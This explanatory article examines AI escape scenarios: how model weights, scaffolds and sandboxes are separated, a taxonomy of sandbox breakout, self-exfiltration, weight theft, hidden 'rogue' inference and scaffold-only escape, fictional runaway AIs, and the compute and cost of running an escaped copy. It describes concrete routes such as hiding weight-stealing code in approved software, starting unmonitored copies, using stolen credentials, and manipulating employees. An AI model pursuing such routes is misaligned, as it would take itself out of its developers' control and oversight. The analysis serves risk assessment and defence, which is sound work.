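# Model size, stolen weights and rented compute in stories of AI escape

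## What would have to leave for an AI to escape?

"AI escape" loosely refers to an artificial intelligence system coming to operate beyond the control of the people who built it. It has long been a subject of fiction, and AI developers, research groups and regulators now plan for some forms of it as a practical risk. Older stories mostly imagined a program that could copy itself to almost any connected computer. Newer ones start from the AI systems of the 2020s, whose core is a file of numbers that can run to terabytes and needs data-center chips to run. In these stories, either someone gets the file out and finds chips for it elsewhere, or the AI keeps running unnoticed where it already is. People disagree about whether this dependence on hardware makes a runaway AI easier to contain.

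### The parts of an agent

The core of a system such as ChatGPT is a model, a network of simple processing units in layers, which pass signals to one another over connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that set those strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at them. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. It works through billions or trillions of examples, and the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can store and copy the finished weights like any other file.

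Running a finished model is called inference. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, chips in a data center combine the words of the request with the weights to produce an answer. Training and inference both use compute, meaning processing power, here mostly that of AI chips. The compute footprint of one running copy of a model is the chips, memory, power and network connections it needs. This footprint is tiny compared with the compute used for training, which makes the weights worth stealing, because anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without having paid to create it.

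A model alone only turns input into output. To make it an agent that can pursue a task over many steps, developers add a scaffold, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it proposes. In Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, Buck Shlegeris expects even a fairly careless company to run inference, the scaffold and the agent's actions on separate computers, because this is already the standard way to build such systems.

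In an invented example, a company called Calder asks its agent, Tern, to find out overnight why a program that loads training data runs slowly.

1. An engineer sends the task to the scaffold server, which keeps Tern's notes and runs the loop. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task, some standing instructions and any useful documents.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to an inference server, which holds the weights and the AI chips. Back comes text in a fixed format, say a command to time each step of the slow program.
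3. The scaffold can now check the command, for instance by putting it to a weaker model that Calder trusts more. It can discard the command or hold it for a human to review.
4. If the command passes, the scaffold forwards it to an execution server. There it runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that is supposed to keep the agent's actions inside it.
5. The result goes back to the scaffold, which adds it to the notes and queries the inference server again, until the task is finished or stuck.

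So Tern has no single location, and a phrase like "the machine the AI is running on" could mean any of three machines. Shlegeris gives the example of an agent that uses Anthropic's model Claude and runs commands on his laptop. The weights stay in Anthropic's data center, and the agent can't reach them any more easily than an outside hacker could.

The separation has exceptions. On small projects the scaffold and the sandbox may share a computer, as they do on that laptop. More seriously, some AI research requires a copy of the weights on the execution server. The company can log and filter every request to weights behind an inference server, but an agent with the weights in its sandbox can, by default, do anything with them.

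### Four events that people call escape

Writers on AI risk use "escape" for most of the ways a developer can lose control of an AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, lists self-exfiltration, model theft and scheming as ways for an agent to escape its developer's control. That grouping does no harm in a study of what a power-seeking agent does afterwards, but it is less useful for a question about hardware, since scheming (an AI covertly pursuing aims its developer does not share) need not move any data.

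Jan Leike proposed a more useful test in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), written while he worked at OpenAI. He held that developers control a model as long as they can shut it off, limit who uses it, move it to other machines and erase it. His rule of thumb for the near future was to ask whether the model runs on the developer's servers. Applied to Tern, the test separates four events, plus a borderline case in which only the scaffold leaves.

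| Event | Where the weights run | Who can switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Tern acts outside its sandbox | Calder's inference servers, as before | Calder |
| Tern copies its own weights out (self-exfiltration) | Calder's servers and someone else's | For the outside copy, whoever runs those machines |
| People steal the weights (weight theft) | The thieves' machines, as well as Calder's | For the stolen copy, the thieves |
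| Tern runs unnoticed inside Calder (hidden inference) | Calder's machines, without the overseers' knowledge | Calder, once it notices |
| Only the scaffold and access credentials leave | Calder's inference servers | Calder, if it can tell which requests to refuse |

**Acting outside the sandbox.** Suppose Tern needs a software package that its sandbox lacks. The sandbox has no internet connection, but it shares a download service with other machines. Tern's commands exploit a flaw in that service and end up running on a stranger's web server. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models exploited shared infrastructure to get online. Calder and the stranger have both had a security breach, but every further command still comes from Calder's inference server through Calder's scaffold. The agent can now act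 on more machines and may have gained access to passwords, data and money, but it still depends on Calder's systems to run. If Calder stops the scaffold or refuses its requests, the agent halts mid-task. Programs that it has already started elsewhere may keep running, as ordinary software with no model directing them.

An agent that has broken out of its sandbox might then look for the weights. Commenters on the 2026 post *but have the weights left the server* argued over how likely this is. One thought that moving through a company's infrastructure to the weights would produce many more signals than breaking out of a sandbox. The post's author agreed that a copied model was not very likely, but still wanted companies to show, after every sandbox escape, that no copy was running on someone else's computer. That seems fair, because separate servers make it unlikely that the weights have left,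 but only an investigation can rule it out.

In **self-exfiltration**, a model copies its own weights to machines that its developer does not control. Leike asked whether a model could "steal" its own weights. He considered this new in the history of computing because self-modifying viruses, which already exist, are simple programs without a language model's broad range of skills. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses a slightly different definition, which covers any copy that reaches storage outside the buildings where the overseers meant the weights to stay. A copy on an idle disk would count, although it does nothing until somebody supplies chips to run it.

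According to Leike, a model could escape by persuading an employee to help, deceiving one through social engineering, or exploiting a security flaw in the systems that run it. Redwood Research describes the technical options in more detail. If the weights are in the sandbox, the agent can try to copy them straight to the internet. It can also attack an inference server from the sandbox or, where agents write much of the company's software, hide code that steals the weights in software the company then installs. Shlegeris thinks this last route is probably the best one that needs no human help. He also thinks ordinary precautions block much of this. The company can block outgoing connections from an inference server, which has no reason to open them, and can cap how much data leaves. The agent also needs a server at the other end to receive a very large file.

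Suppose Tern copies its weights out anyway. Calder lets Tern propose changes to the company's server software, and a tired reviewer approves one that sends the weights, piece by piece, to the scaffold server and from there to a rented machine. The next morning Tern is still working at Calder and nothing looks wrong, but a second copy now exists. If that copy finds the compute to run, it will run without Calder's monitoring. Deleting Calder's own copy would not affect the second one. Calder still legally owns the model and can write to the rented machine's operator, but as Leike pointed out, the operator may not answer or cooperate. He also thought that exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse, because backups are easy to make and hard to find.

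His post was about whether a model is able to copy itself out. A model with that ability may never use it, or may use it because a person told it to. The problem doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their developers gave up this kind of control when they let anyone download and run the weights.

**Weight theft.** In this version a contractor with access to the weights passes them to a foreign intelligence service. The loss to Calder is much the same, and security writers often treat the two events as one. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) define weight exfiltration as an unauthorised copy made by "a rogue human or AI". They note that in either case the model leaves the developer's control entirely, and its new holders can train away the safety measures. They also quote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose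 AI, which covers both cases with the term "(self-)exfiltration". The grouping suits people guarding the file, because an upload limit works against both a spy and a model.

Theft and self-exfiltration have little in common from the AI's side. Tern has changed owners and now runs in the intelligence service's data center, where the service wrote its scaffold and controls its off switch. To become independent, Tern would still have to escape from the thieves, who may be more careless than Calder was or much stricter. Some cases are mixed. If Tern persuades the contractor to steal the file and send it to a server that Tern can use, the event fits Leike's account of self-exfiltration, although a human did the copying.

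**Hidden inference.** The weights need not go anywhere for Calder to lose track of its model. Shlegeris introduced the term "rogue deployment" in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* for any running copy of a model that lacks the developer's safety measures. His term covers self-exfiltrated and stolen copies, and also copies that run inside the developer's own data center. Hidden inference is this internal kind, with the addition that the overseers do not know about it. (It can happen at a customer's site as well, if the customer hosts the weights.)

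Suppose Tern is given a research task that puts the weights on its execution server, with 100 hours of chip time for further training. Tern writes a short scaffold and uses some of those hours to start a second Tern, which no monitor watches. Shlegeris thinks about twenty lines of simple Python could be enough. This worries him mainly because starting an unwatched copy takes very few actions, while a catastrophe takes many, each of which the safety measures have a chance to catch. Tern could also point a rogue scaffold at Calder's regular inference server, but even basic monitoring there should catch the blatant cases. People can do the same things. An employee might skip the safety steps out of laziness or for private gain, and hackers who cannot get the weights out might run the model where it is and use it remotely.

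The hidden copy gets excellent chips at Calder's expense, and no large file has to leave the company. How much it can do depends on how much compute it can take without anyone noticing. Shlegeris gives a range from ten chips for an hour to most of a data center. Calder's ability to stop it also varies, and Dean distinguishes two degrees. In partial subversion, the AI can run unmonitored work, and the humans either don't know or can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. In full subversion, the AI also controls whether the machines are on or off, so people would have to physically alter the hardware. Even then, they know where the machines are. For that reason, Redwood Research considers internal deployments possibly much harder to prevent than exfiltration, but easier to shut down afterwards.

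This is the only one of the four events that outside evaluators have examined at several companies at once. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR defined a rogue deployment more narrowly, as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

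### When only the scaffold leaves

A commenter on *but have the weights left the server* described a case that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. A scaffold (the comment calls it a "harness") is ordinary software that needs no AI chips, so Tern could copy its scaffold and notes to a cheap rented server, along with an engineer's stolen access key. The scaffold would then keep sending prompts to the model on Calder's inference servers. The weights would not have moved, but the agent's memory and loop would be out of Calder's reach. With enough keys, the agent could run as many copies as Calder's servers would support.

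Such an agent depends on its developer for every step, and it would need a steady supply of stolen keys because they expire or get cancelled. The commenter suggested that the agent could instead pay for inference with stolen money once the model is on public sale, and that copies of the scaffold could lie dormant in obscure parts of the developer's servers until around the expected release date. Calder can still refuse any request it recognises as Tern's, but those requests arrive with valid credentials and may look like anyone else's. If Calder cannot pick them out, the only sure way to stop Tern is to stop serving the model altogether.

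## How did AIs escape in stories written before large models?

Most people who wrote about runaway AI before 2020 pictured a single program that could run on whatever computer it reached. It escaped by copying itself, and shutting down one machine did little good while others held copies. A few writers tied their AI to a particular installation, so they needed another reason why nobody could switch it off. Tern, the invented agent at Calder, instead consists of a scaffold that runs almost anywhere and a huge file of weights that needs AI chips.

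| Work | What the program or AI consists of | Where it runs | How it moves or grows | Obstacle to switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) | A worm of more than a billion bits (125 MB), with no mind of its own | A data network that covers a continent | Copies segments of itself to new machines | Surviving segments replace lost ones |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | A learning program with 5,800 MB of memory at its disposal | About 20,000 mainframes | Breaks into computers over telephone links | Nobody can find every copy |
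| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Software without a core | Thousands of computers | Spreads as a virus | No central machine exists |
| *Colossus* (1966) | One giant computer | A fortress in the Rocky Mountains | Links up with its Soviet counterpart and orders a successor | It controls nuclear missiles |
| *Person of Interest*, "YHWH" (2015) | A core that fits into just under 9 TB | Boxes on the US power grid, then a briefcase | Has workers install hardware for it | Its enemies must attack the whole grid, and nearly succeed |

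### Programs that spread by themselves

John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* is set in a North America where one data network holds everyone's records. Nick Haflinger, a fugitive from a government school for gifted children, writes "tapeworms", programs that travel through the network and carry out his instructions. The last of them publishes the government's secrets. None of the tapeworms is an AI, but they escape as later writers' AIs would. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) quotes a passage in which the worm's creator explains that if someone disables a segment, the worm sends for a copy from another station. In a second passage, a subordinate reports in despair that the worm has "passed a billion bits" and that only demolishing the network could kill it.

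A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video today, but it was a lot of data in 1975. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, sent data between sites at about 50,000 bits a second, so a billion bits would have taken five and a half hours over one of its lines. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011) recalls that a top university mainframe of the 1970s had 3 megabytes of memory, so the worm would have filled the memory of more than forty such machines. Brunner avoided this problem by splitting the worm across machines, so that none had to hold all of it.

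Shoch and Hupp built real worms at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where over a hundred Alto computers shared a network and many stood idle at night. A running segment of the worm would check whether another machine was free. If it was, the segment sent it a request to restart and load its program from the segment, and the new copy then searched for the next machine. The segments exchanged messages, and when one stopped responding, the others started a replacement.

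One night John Shoch and Jon Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that one copy of the program had been damaged in transit, so each machine that loaded it crashed at once and the worm kept looking for more. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, where the two couldn't stop them by hand. But they had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that they sent across the network to shut down every worm. This left a hundred dead machines around the building. A real worm could get out of hand, but people who had planned ahead could easily stop it. It could also spread only to machines set to accept a restart request, because nothing on the network could force an Alto to restart.

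The worm in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* can think. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program that breaks into a mainframe, claims part of its memory under the name P-1 and spreads over telephone links to other computers, keeping what it has learned about breaking in. According to a 1977 Kirkus review, it takes control of 114 systems on its first day. Burgess tries to stop it with a "killer" program and concludes that it is dead when it stops responding, but it has learned to hide. Three years later, P-1 contacts him in fluent English and reports that it controls 20,000 mainframes with a total of 5,800 megabytes of memory, or about 0.3 megabytes each.

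Ryan thought about hardware more than most authors did. SF Potpourri (2014) quotes a passage in which the program reaches a site with a "massive" 48 megabytes of storage and takes 18 without slowing the computer. Its history file later grows to 115 megabytes and needs two dozen systems. The reviewer found such figures unintentionally funny, but Ryan's reasoning is still sound. A program running on stolen capacity is exposed when the owners' own work slows down, and the same is true of hidden inference today.

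P-1 also wants better hardware, which drives the plot. It pays Burgess to develop a new kind of memory, a 4-gigabyte unit that could hold the entire program in one place, and it tries to get into a secure government computer. The better hardware makes P-1 more capable, but also easier to attack once it is running at the government site. Soldiers destroy the microwave antennas through which it tries to flee, and the fight ends with the building blown up. Months later Burgess's widow types P-1's name at a Waterloo terminal and gets an answer, so some of the program must have survived on ordinary mainframes. In 1981 Donald Byrd complained in the magazine *BYTE* that Ryan expected too much of 1970s IBM machines and could have set the book in the 1990s, on imaginary ones.

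By the time of *Terminator 3*, people had the internet at home. In the film, Skynet, the military AI that sets out to exterminate humanity, spreads through the world's computers as a virus. The heroes fly to a mountain base to destroy its core, but find an old fallout shelter for officials. According to Terminator Wiki's *Terminator 3*, Skynet has no core because it is software running on thousands of computers. Edwards, in *'Terminator 3': Average movie, fantastic ending*, thinks this makes Skynet a much greater threat than a supercomputer in a desert cavern. The film doesn't need to explain how an AI that can run a nuclear war fits onto those machines, because the audience already knows that viruses run on them.

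### Computers that had to stay put

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, by contrast, the novel's United States of North America hands its nuclear arsenal to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains and deliberately makes the decision irreversible. Everyone knows where Colossus is. It soon demands a connection to Guardian, its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile and refuses to shoot down the other's until the governments restore the link. Engineers then try to disarm the warheads one at a time during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates the warhead they have tampered with and destroys Los Angeles in punishment.

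Colossus never escapes in the sense of moving elsewhere. It survives through deterrence, as a nuclear-armed state does, and it needs people to build anything bigger. Near the end, it orders its designer to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight and has the residents evicted to make room.

The television series *Person of Interest* comes closest to present concerns. Its AI, the Machine, sifts surveillance data to predict terrorist attacks and starts out on government hardware at the Hanford nuclear site. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, it impersonates an official to confirm the order for its own removal, then leaves node by node over five weeks. The Machine has set up a company whose staff attach boxes to the power grid and are not allowed to look inside them. The Machine's signals travel in unused capacity on the grid's copper wires.

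In "YHWH", a Person of Interest episode that aired in May 2015, a rival AI named Samaritan discovers where the Machine is running and sends power surges and brownouts through the grid. This drives the Machine back to a substation in Brooklyn, where its creator, Harold Finch, tries to save it in a briefcase full of memory chips. Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH* counts 70 chips of 128 gigabytes each, just under 9 terabytes in total, and supposes that a fictional compression method stretches this to many petabytes. Even so, only the Machine's core gets out, with just enough to rebuild the rest.

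The Machine can't think or communicate while it is stored in the case. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Final Season Premiere Recap* (2016) describes how the next episode opens with the battery dying and the code not yet unpacked. Finch plugs the case into his workstation, which can't handle the code, and the attempt ends in an electrical fire. His team unpacks the Machine on a cluster of 300 PlayStation 3 consoles and later steals 64 GPU blades, server boards with graphics chips, to give it enough processing power. Self-exfiltration has the same two stages, copying the file and then finding chips to run it on.

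Some viewers anticipated the problem of finding enough hardware. In the comments under Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2015), one called the power-grid idea implausible and said Finch could never afford a big enough server farm, so the heroes would have to storm Samaritan's headquarters and load the Machine onto its hardware. Another replied that data can be sent over power lines. The first answered that the Machine was more than network traffic, and needed its surveillance feeds as well as computing power. The final episode was less strict about these requirements. Compressed copies of both AIs upload themselves to a satellite, and a week later the Machine's copy downloads itself to Finch's computers and starts up again.

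### The AI in a box

Outside fiction, the discussion of escape centered for years on the AI-box problem. In Goedecke's version, from *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, a lone genius disables a laptop's internet access and then creates an AI on it one night. The AI can only exchange text with its creator, and the question is whether it could talk its way out.

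In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to show that an AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in typed conversations of at least two hours, and a volunteer who was sure of resisting played the gatekeeper. The first two gatekeepers both let him out. He later played three more games for money, winning one and losing two, and never published how he had won. These games are weak evidence about AI, since a human played the part and the gatekeepers risked at most some money. Still, they persuaded many readers that a human guard could not be relied on to keep an AI contained.

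In the game, the gatekeeper lets the AI out by typing that he does so. Nobody asks how long the upload will take or what computer will receive it. Goedecke thinks this is because people imagined a normal program that could copy itself quickly and run unnoticed on ordinary hardware. Other warnings from the period fit this explanation. Steve Omohundro began *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would break into other machines and copy itself. In a 2015 essay quoted by Mind Matters (2019), Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute expected a general AI with internet access to be able to hack thousands of computers, and compared the difficulty of shutting it down to the trouble people already have with computer viruses.

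In Yudkowsky's best-known escape story, the AI can stay where it is. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the story for *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person works out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, then pays or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive. The mixture assembles into a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines until the AI can make whatever it wants, including new computers. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week, which at the AI's speed is more than 19,000 years of thinking.

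Only email leaves the building in this story, so the escape would work just as well for an AI whose weights filled a data center. It requires a very capable AI and proteins predictable enough to design without long rounds of trial and error in a laboratory, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was describing something imaginary. But the story shows why large weights did not necessarily reassure people who expected superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued for assuming the worst, on the principle that a safety design is faulty if it fails against an all-powerful AI.

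### Hardware overhang

Safety writers of the time mostly saw hardware as one of an AI's strengths. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, put hardware first among four kinds of advantage that an AI might have over human decision-makers. An AI can run on faster processors or on more of them, while a person has only one brain.

The most influential form of this idea is hardware overhang, the possibility that by the time someone works out the software for human-level AI, the world will already have far more computing power than the software needs. Suppose that running such an AI takes a computer that costs $1 million today, that the price halves every two years, and that nobody works out the program for another 20 years. By then the computer costs about $1,000, so a thousand copies can run on $1 million of hardware, or for free if they can run on hacked machines.

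Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) called this a "computing overhang" and pointed out that AIs could then copy themselves across existing computers until they outnumbered people. They did not assume that Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue, or that progress in hardware determines progress in software. But their argument requires software to be the last piece developed. If hardware comes last, the first human-level AI will run on some of the most powerful computers in existence, and few others will be able to run a copy.

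Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built both ideas into *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI takeover in four phases:

1. Researchers build an early AI that still depends on them for its improvement.
2. The AI becomes better at AI research than they are and improves itself rapidly.
3. It prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative while it works on a plan.
4. It acts openly, once it is too strong for anyone to stop.

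Bostrom's AI escapes in the third phase. If it is on an isolated computer, it persuades its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection or hacks its way out. Spreading over the internet gives it more hardware and knowledge, but it already works well on the computer where it started, so it doesn't need the extra machines. Bostrom suggested putting a metal mesh around the computer in case the AI found a way to turn its own circuits into a radio transmitter. He also considered the cost of computing power, noting that in the short run twice the money buys roughly twice the computers. But in his main scenario the AI has so many ways of getting money or machines that this cost hardly slows it down.

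Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote more about the cost of computing. In the opening tale of *Life 3.0* (2017), a company's secret team develops an AI named Prometheus and pays for its growth by renting cloud computers from Amazon to do small paid tasks online. The tasks earn more than the rent, so the operation can keep expanding. The plan resembles that of a newer story about rogue replication, except that at this stage people run the business and keep Prometheus cut off from the internet.

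Later in the book, Tegmark considers how Prometheus might break out. In one version, it picks a team member whose wife has recently died, imitates her, and persuades him to connect her old laptop to the sealed system, then breaks into the laptop and escapes through it. In other versions, it finds a flaw in its software confinement or recruits outside help with messages hidden in its products. The grieving husband is a more believable weak point than any piece of equipment, and a commercial AI lab has thousands of employees who might be manipulated as he was. The laptop is a less believable escape route now than when Tegmark wrote the book. He could use it because his readers did not expect Prometheus to be too large for a laptop.

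### Why a small program was a reasonable guess

Worms were the only programs that had ever escaped, so they were the natural model for writers. Creeper, an experimental program at the company BBN, was moving between mainframes on the ARPANET by 1971. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread over the early internet. About a week later, Brunner discussed whether his novel had inspired it in the Los Angeles Times article *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*. Both worms ran on fewer kinds of machine than fictional ones did. Creeper ran only on one type of computer with one operating system, and Morris's worm ran on two types of machine with Berkeley's version of Unix. A writer could reasonably expect a clever program to get around this limit by rewriting itself for each new machine.

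There were also respectable estimates of how big an intelligent program would be, some of them small. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion bits of storage to pass for human in a typed conversation. Brunner's worm causes panic at that same size. A terabyte, a convenient unit for the largest models today, is eight thousand times a billion bits.

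Another estimate started from the human genome, which contains the instructions for growing a brain along with the rest of the body. Its three billion letters take two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the genome is so repetitive that it would compress to between 30 and 100 megabytes. If evolution could specify a brain in so little space, perhaps an engineer could too. But the genome specifies a brain that has not learned anything yet, and Kurzweil estimated that a person remembers about ten trillion bits, a little over a terabyte.

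People who expected AIs to be large could also expect them to run on small computers. Kurzweil predicted that a machine the size of a personal computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020. On that forecast, a terabyte-sized AI could still have escaped to any of millions of personal computers, and the idea of an AI loose on ordinary computers would have remained plausible.

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky thought it very doubtful that AI was only waiting for bigger computers. He compared the early hope that trained networks of simple units would turn out intelligent to alchemy, and he preferred designs that engineers understand. In *New report*, the 2013 announcement of a paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, he attributed the growth of our ancestors' brains to better wiring, which had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. He therefore did not treat that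 growth as direct evidence of how much intelligence comes from size alone. If the wiring matters most, a good enough design might need little hardware.

He did see the other possibility. He wrote in the chapter that more computing power lets people build an AI with less understanding of how it works, which he considered dangerous. That fairly describes how large models came about. He also expected an upload, a person whose brain has been scanned and simulated neuron by neuron, to need far more computing power than the brain itself has, because the simulation has to reproduce the brain's messy biology. The weights of a large model are somewhat like an upload, because they hold what the network picked up in training and nobody knows how to write the same abilities down as a short program.

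## How much hardware does a frontier model need, and is the need falling?

The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. Developers state the number in parameters, which here means the same as weights. A byte is eight bits, so a model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

A model runs at full speed only if its whole file fits into the fast memory on the AI chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual data-center chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes (GB), so a standard server with eight of them has 640 GB. The trillion-parameter model fits on that server only at 4 bits, with at most 140 GB to spare. The chips need the remainder as working memory, much of it for the cache, which holds intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) they have already processed.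 An agent that has worked on a task for hours has processed many tokens and may need a large cache.

Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, according to vLLM (2026), a project that develops widely used inference software. Suppose the weights of Tern, Calder's invented agent, fill 5 TB. Tern would need at least 18 B300s just to hold the weights, since 17 hold only 4.9 TB. If the chips come in servers of eight, Tern would need three servers, or 24 chips.

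### The largest models that anyone can download

The largest open-weight models of late 2026 have almost three trillion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its documentation (*Kimi K3*). In November it released the weights of an improved version, K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the same file size for both. MiniMax, a Chinese competitor, announced the 2.74-trillion-parameter M4 on December 3 and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). The largest recent European release, Mistral's Large 4, has 1 trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large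 4 model* (2026).

At 4 bits each, K3's parameters should take up 1.4 TB. The file that the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded for *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) was larger, at 1.56 TB, because the 4-bit format needs some extra numbers and not every part of the model uses it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, so any figure for them is an outside estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make a 3.6 TB file at 16 bits per parameter. Tern's 5 TB is plausible for a closed model of 2026.

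K3 and M4 are "mixtures of experts". Nearly every layer of K3 contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through 16 of them. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, to produce each token. M4 uses 66 billion, or 2.4% of its total. This saves a great deal of calculation but no storage, because the next token may go through any of the other experts.

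### What one running copy costs

According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300s. Together the chips have 2,304 GB of memory, so the weights leave about 740 GB for everything else. On the B200, which has less memory, K3 needs at least sixteen chips. The number of chips needed also depends on the setup. For the 141 GB H200, vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends two servers, while NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses four (32 chips).

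A model can sometimes run on chips that are missing from its list of supported hardware. vLLM's recipe for K3 did not include the H100, but Hyperstack got the model running on H100s the day after Moonshot released the weights. Twenty H100s had enough memory to hold the file, but Hyperstack used 32 because the software has to divide the model into equal parts, and no smaller workable number had enough memory. The server accepted prompts of up to a million tokens, although it had cache space for only about 140,000, according to its log. If nothing goes wrong, getting from renting the machines to a working model takes about 52 minutes and costs $55, mostly for the time spent downloading the file.

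Hyperstack charged $2 per H100 per hour at its spot rate, a discount for spare machines that the company can take back at any time. For the B300, *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a measured speed of 6,083 tokens per second per chip, at $0.10 per million tokens. That is about 22 million tokens an hour, which implies a price of about $2.20 per chip per hour. SemiAnalysis assumed the prices of the largest cloud companies, and a renter would pay more.

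| Model | Weights file | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 8 H100s | $16 at the spot rate |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 8 B300s | About $18 at large cloud companies' prices |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 32 H100s | $64 at the spot rate |
| Tern (invented) | 5 TB | 24 B300s | About $53 at large cloud companies' prices |

Running the 32 H100s for a year would cost about $560,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a company or a successful criminal group.

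One running copy can also handle many conversations at once, because the chips can read a set of weights from memory and use it for several conversations before moving on to the next set. When Hyperstack sent its server a single request, it produced 5.8 tokens per second. With four simultaneous requests, it produced 3.5 tokens per second for each, or 14 in total, and it had room for 49 requests. An escaped model with enough hardware for one copy could therefore run dozens of agents on separate tasks, although each would be slower than a single agent running alone.

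### Why too little fast memory makes a model slow

A model produces its output one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read every weight used to compute it. Speed therefore depends heavily on how fast the weights can reach the processor. An H100 reads its memory at about 3 TB per second, so eight of them together can read 0.5 TB of weights in about 20 milliseconds.

If the file doesn't fit in memory, the software can leave it on a solid-state drive and load it piece by piece. The output is the same, but it takes much longer. A good drive reads about 7 GB per second. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so a 1 TB file takes about 143 seconds per token. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3% of a file that size for each token reads only 30 GB, which takes about four seconds. It can run somewhat faster if the computer keeps in memory the parts that every token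 uses.

A large server may have enough ordinary memory to hold the whole file. If it reads that memory at 400 GB per second and its processor can do the calculations fast enough, the same mixture of experts could produce up to 13 tokens per second without any AI chips. So an escaped model without AI chips wouldn't necessarily be limited to the speed at which a drive can supply its weights.

At four seconds per token, an agent needs just over an hour to write a thousand tokens, about a page and a half of text. It could still answer emails or move money between accounts, but it could take only about twenty steps of that length in a day, and a security team would have an hour to respond to each one. The same agent on good hardware would take a few seconds per step.

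MiniMax designed M4 around China's shortage of fast memory. Mediasat describes a new method that shrinks M4's cache to a quarter of its size, and another that moves most of it to solid-state drives. In MiniMax's own benchmark, M4 on a Huawei chip had three times the total throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half the fast memory and 13% of the computing power. The two chips ran different models, so the result is little evidence of which chip is better. But it suggests that developers can design large models to need less of the scarcest hardware, and that Chinese developers have a strong reason to do so.

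### Splitting a model across the internet

An AI without a data center might try to spread itself over many ordinary computers, as fictional AIs did. In the usual method, each computer holds a few consecutive layers of the model, and each token passes through the computers in order. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. Sixteen of these cards could just hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, and twenty would leave some working memory. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one home to the next, twenty steps take a second, so the model would write about one token per second even if the calculations took no time.

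In 2022 the Petals project came close to this estimate when it ran BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards over the internet at about one token per second.

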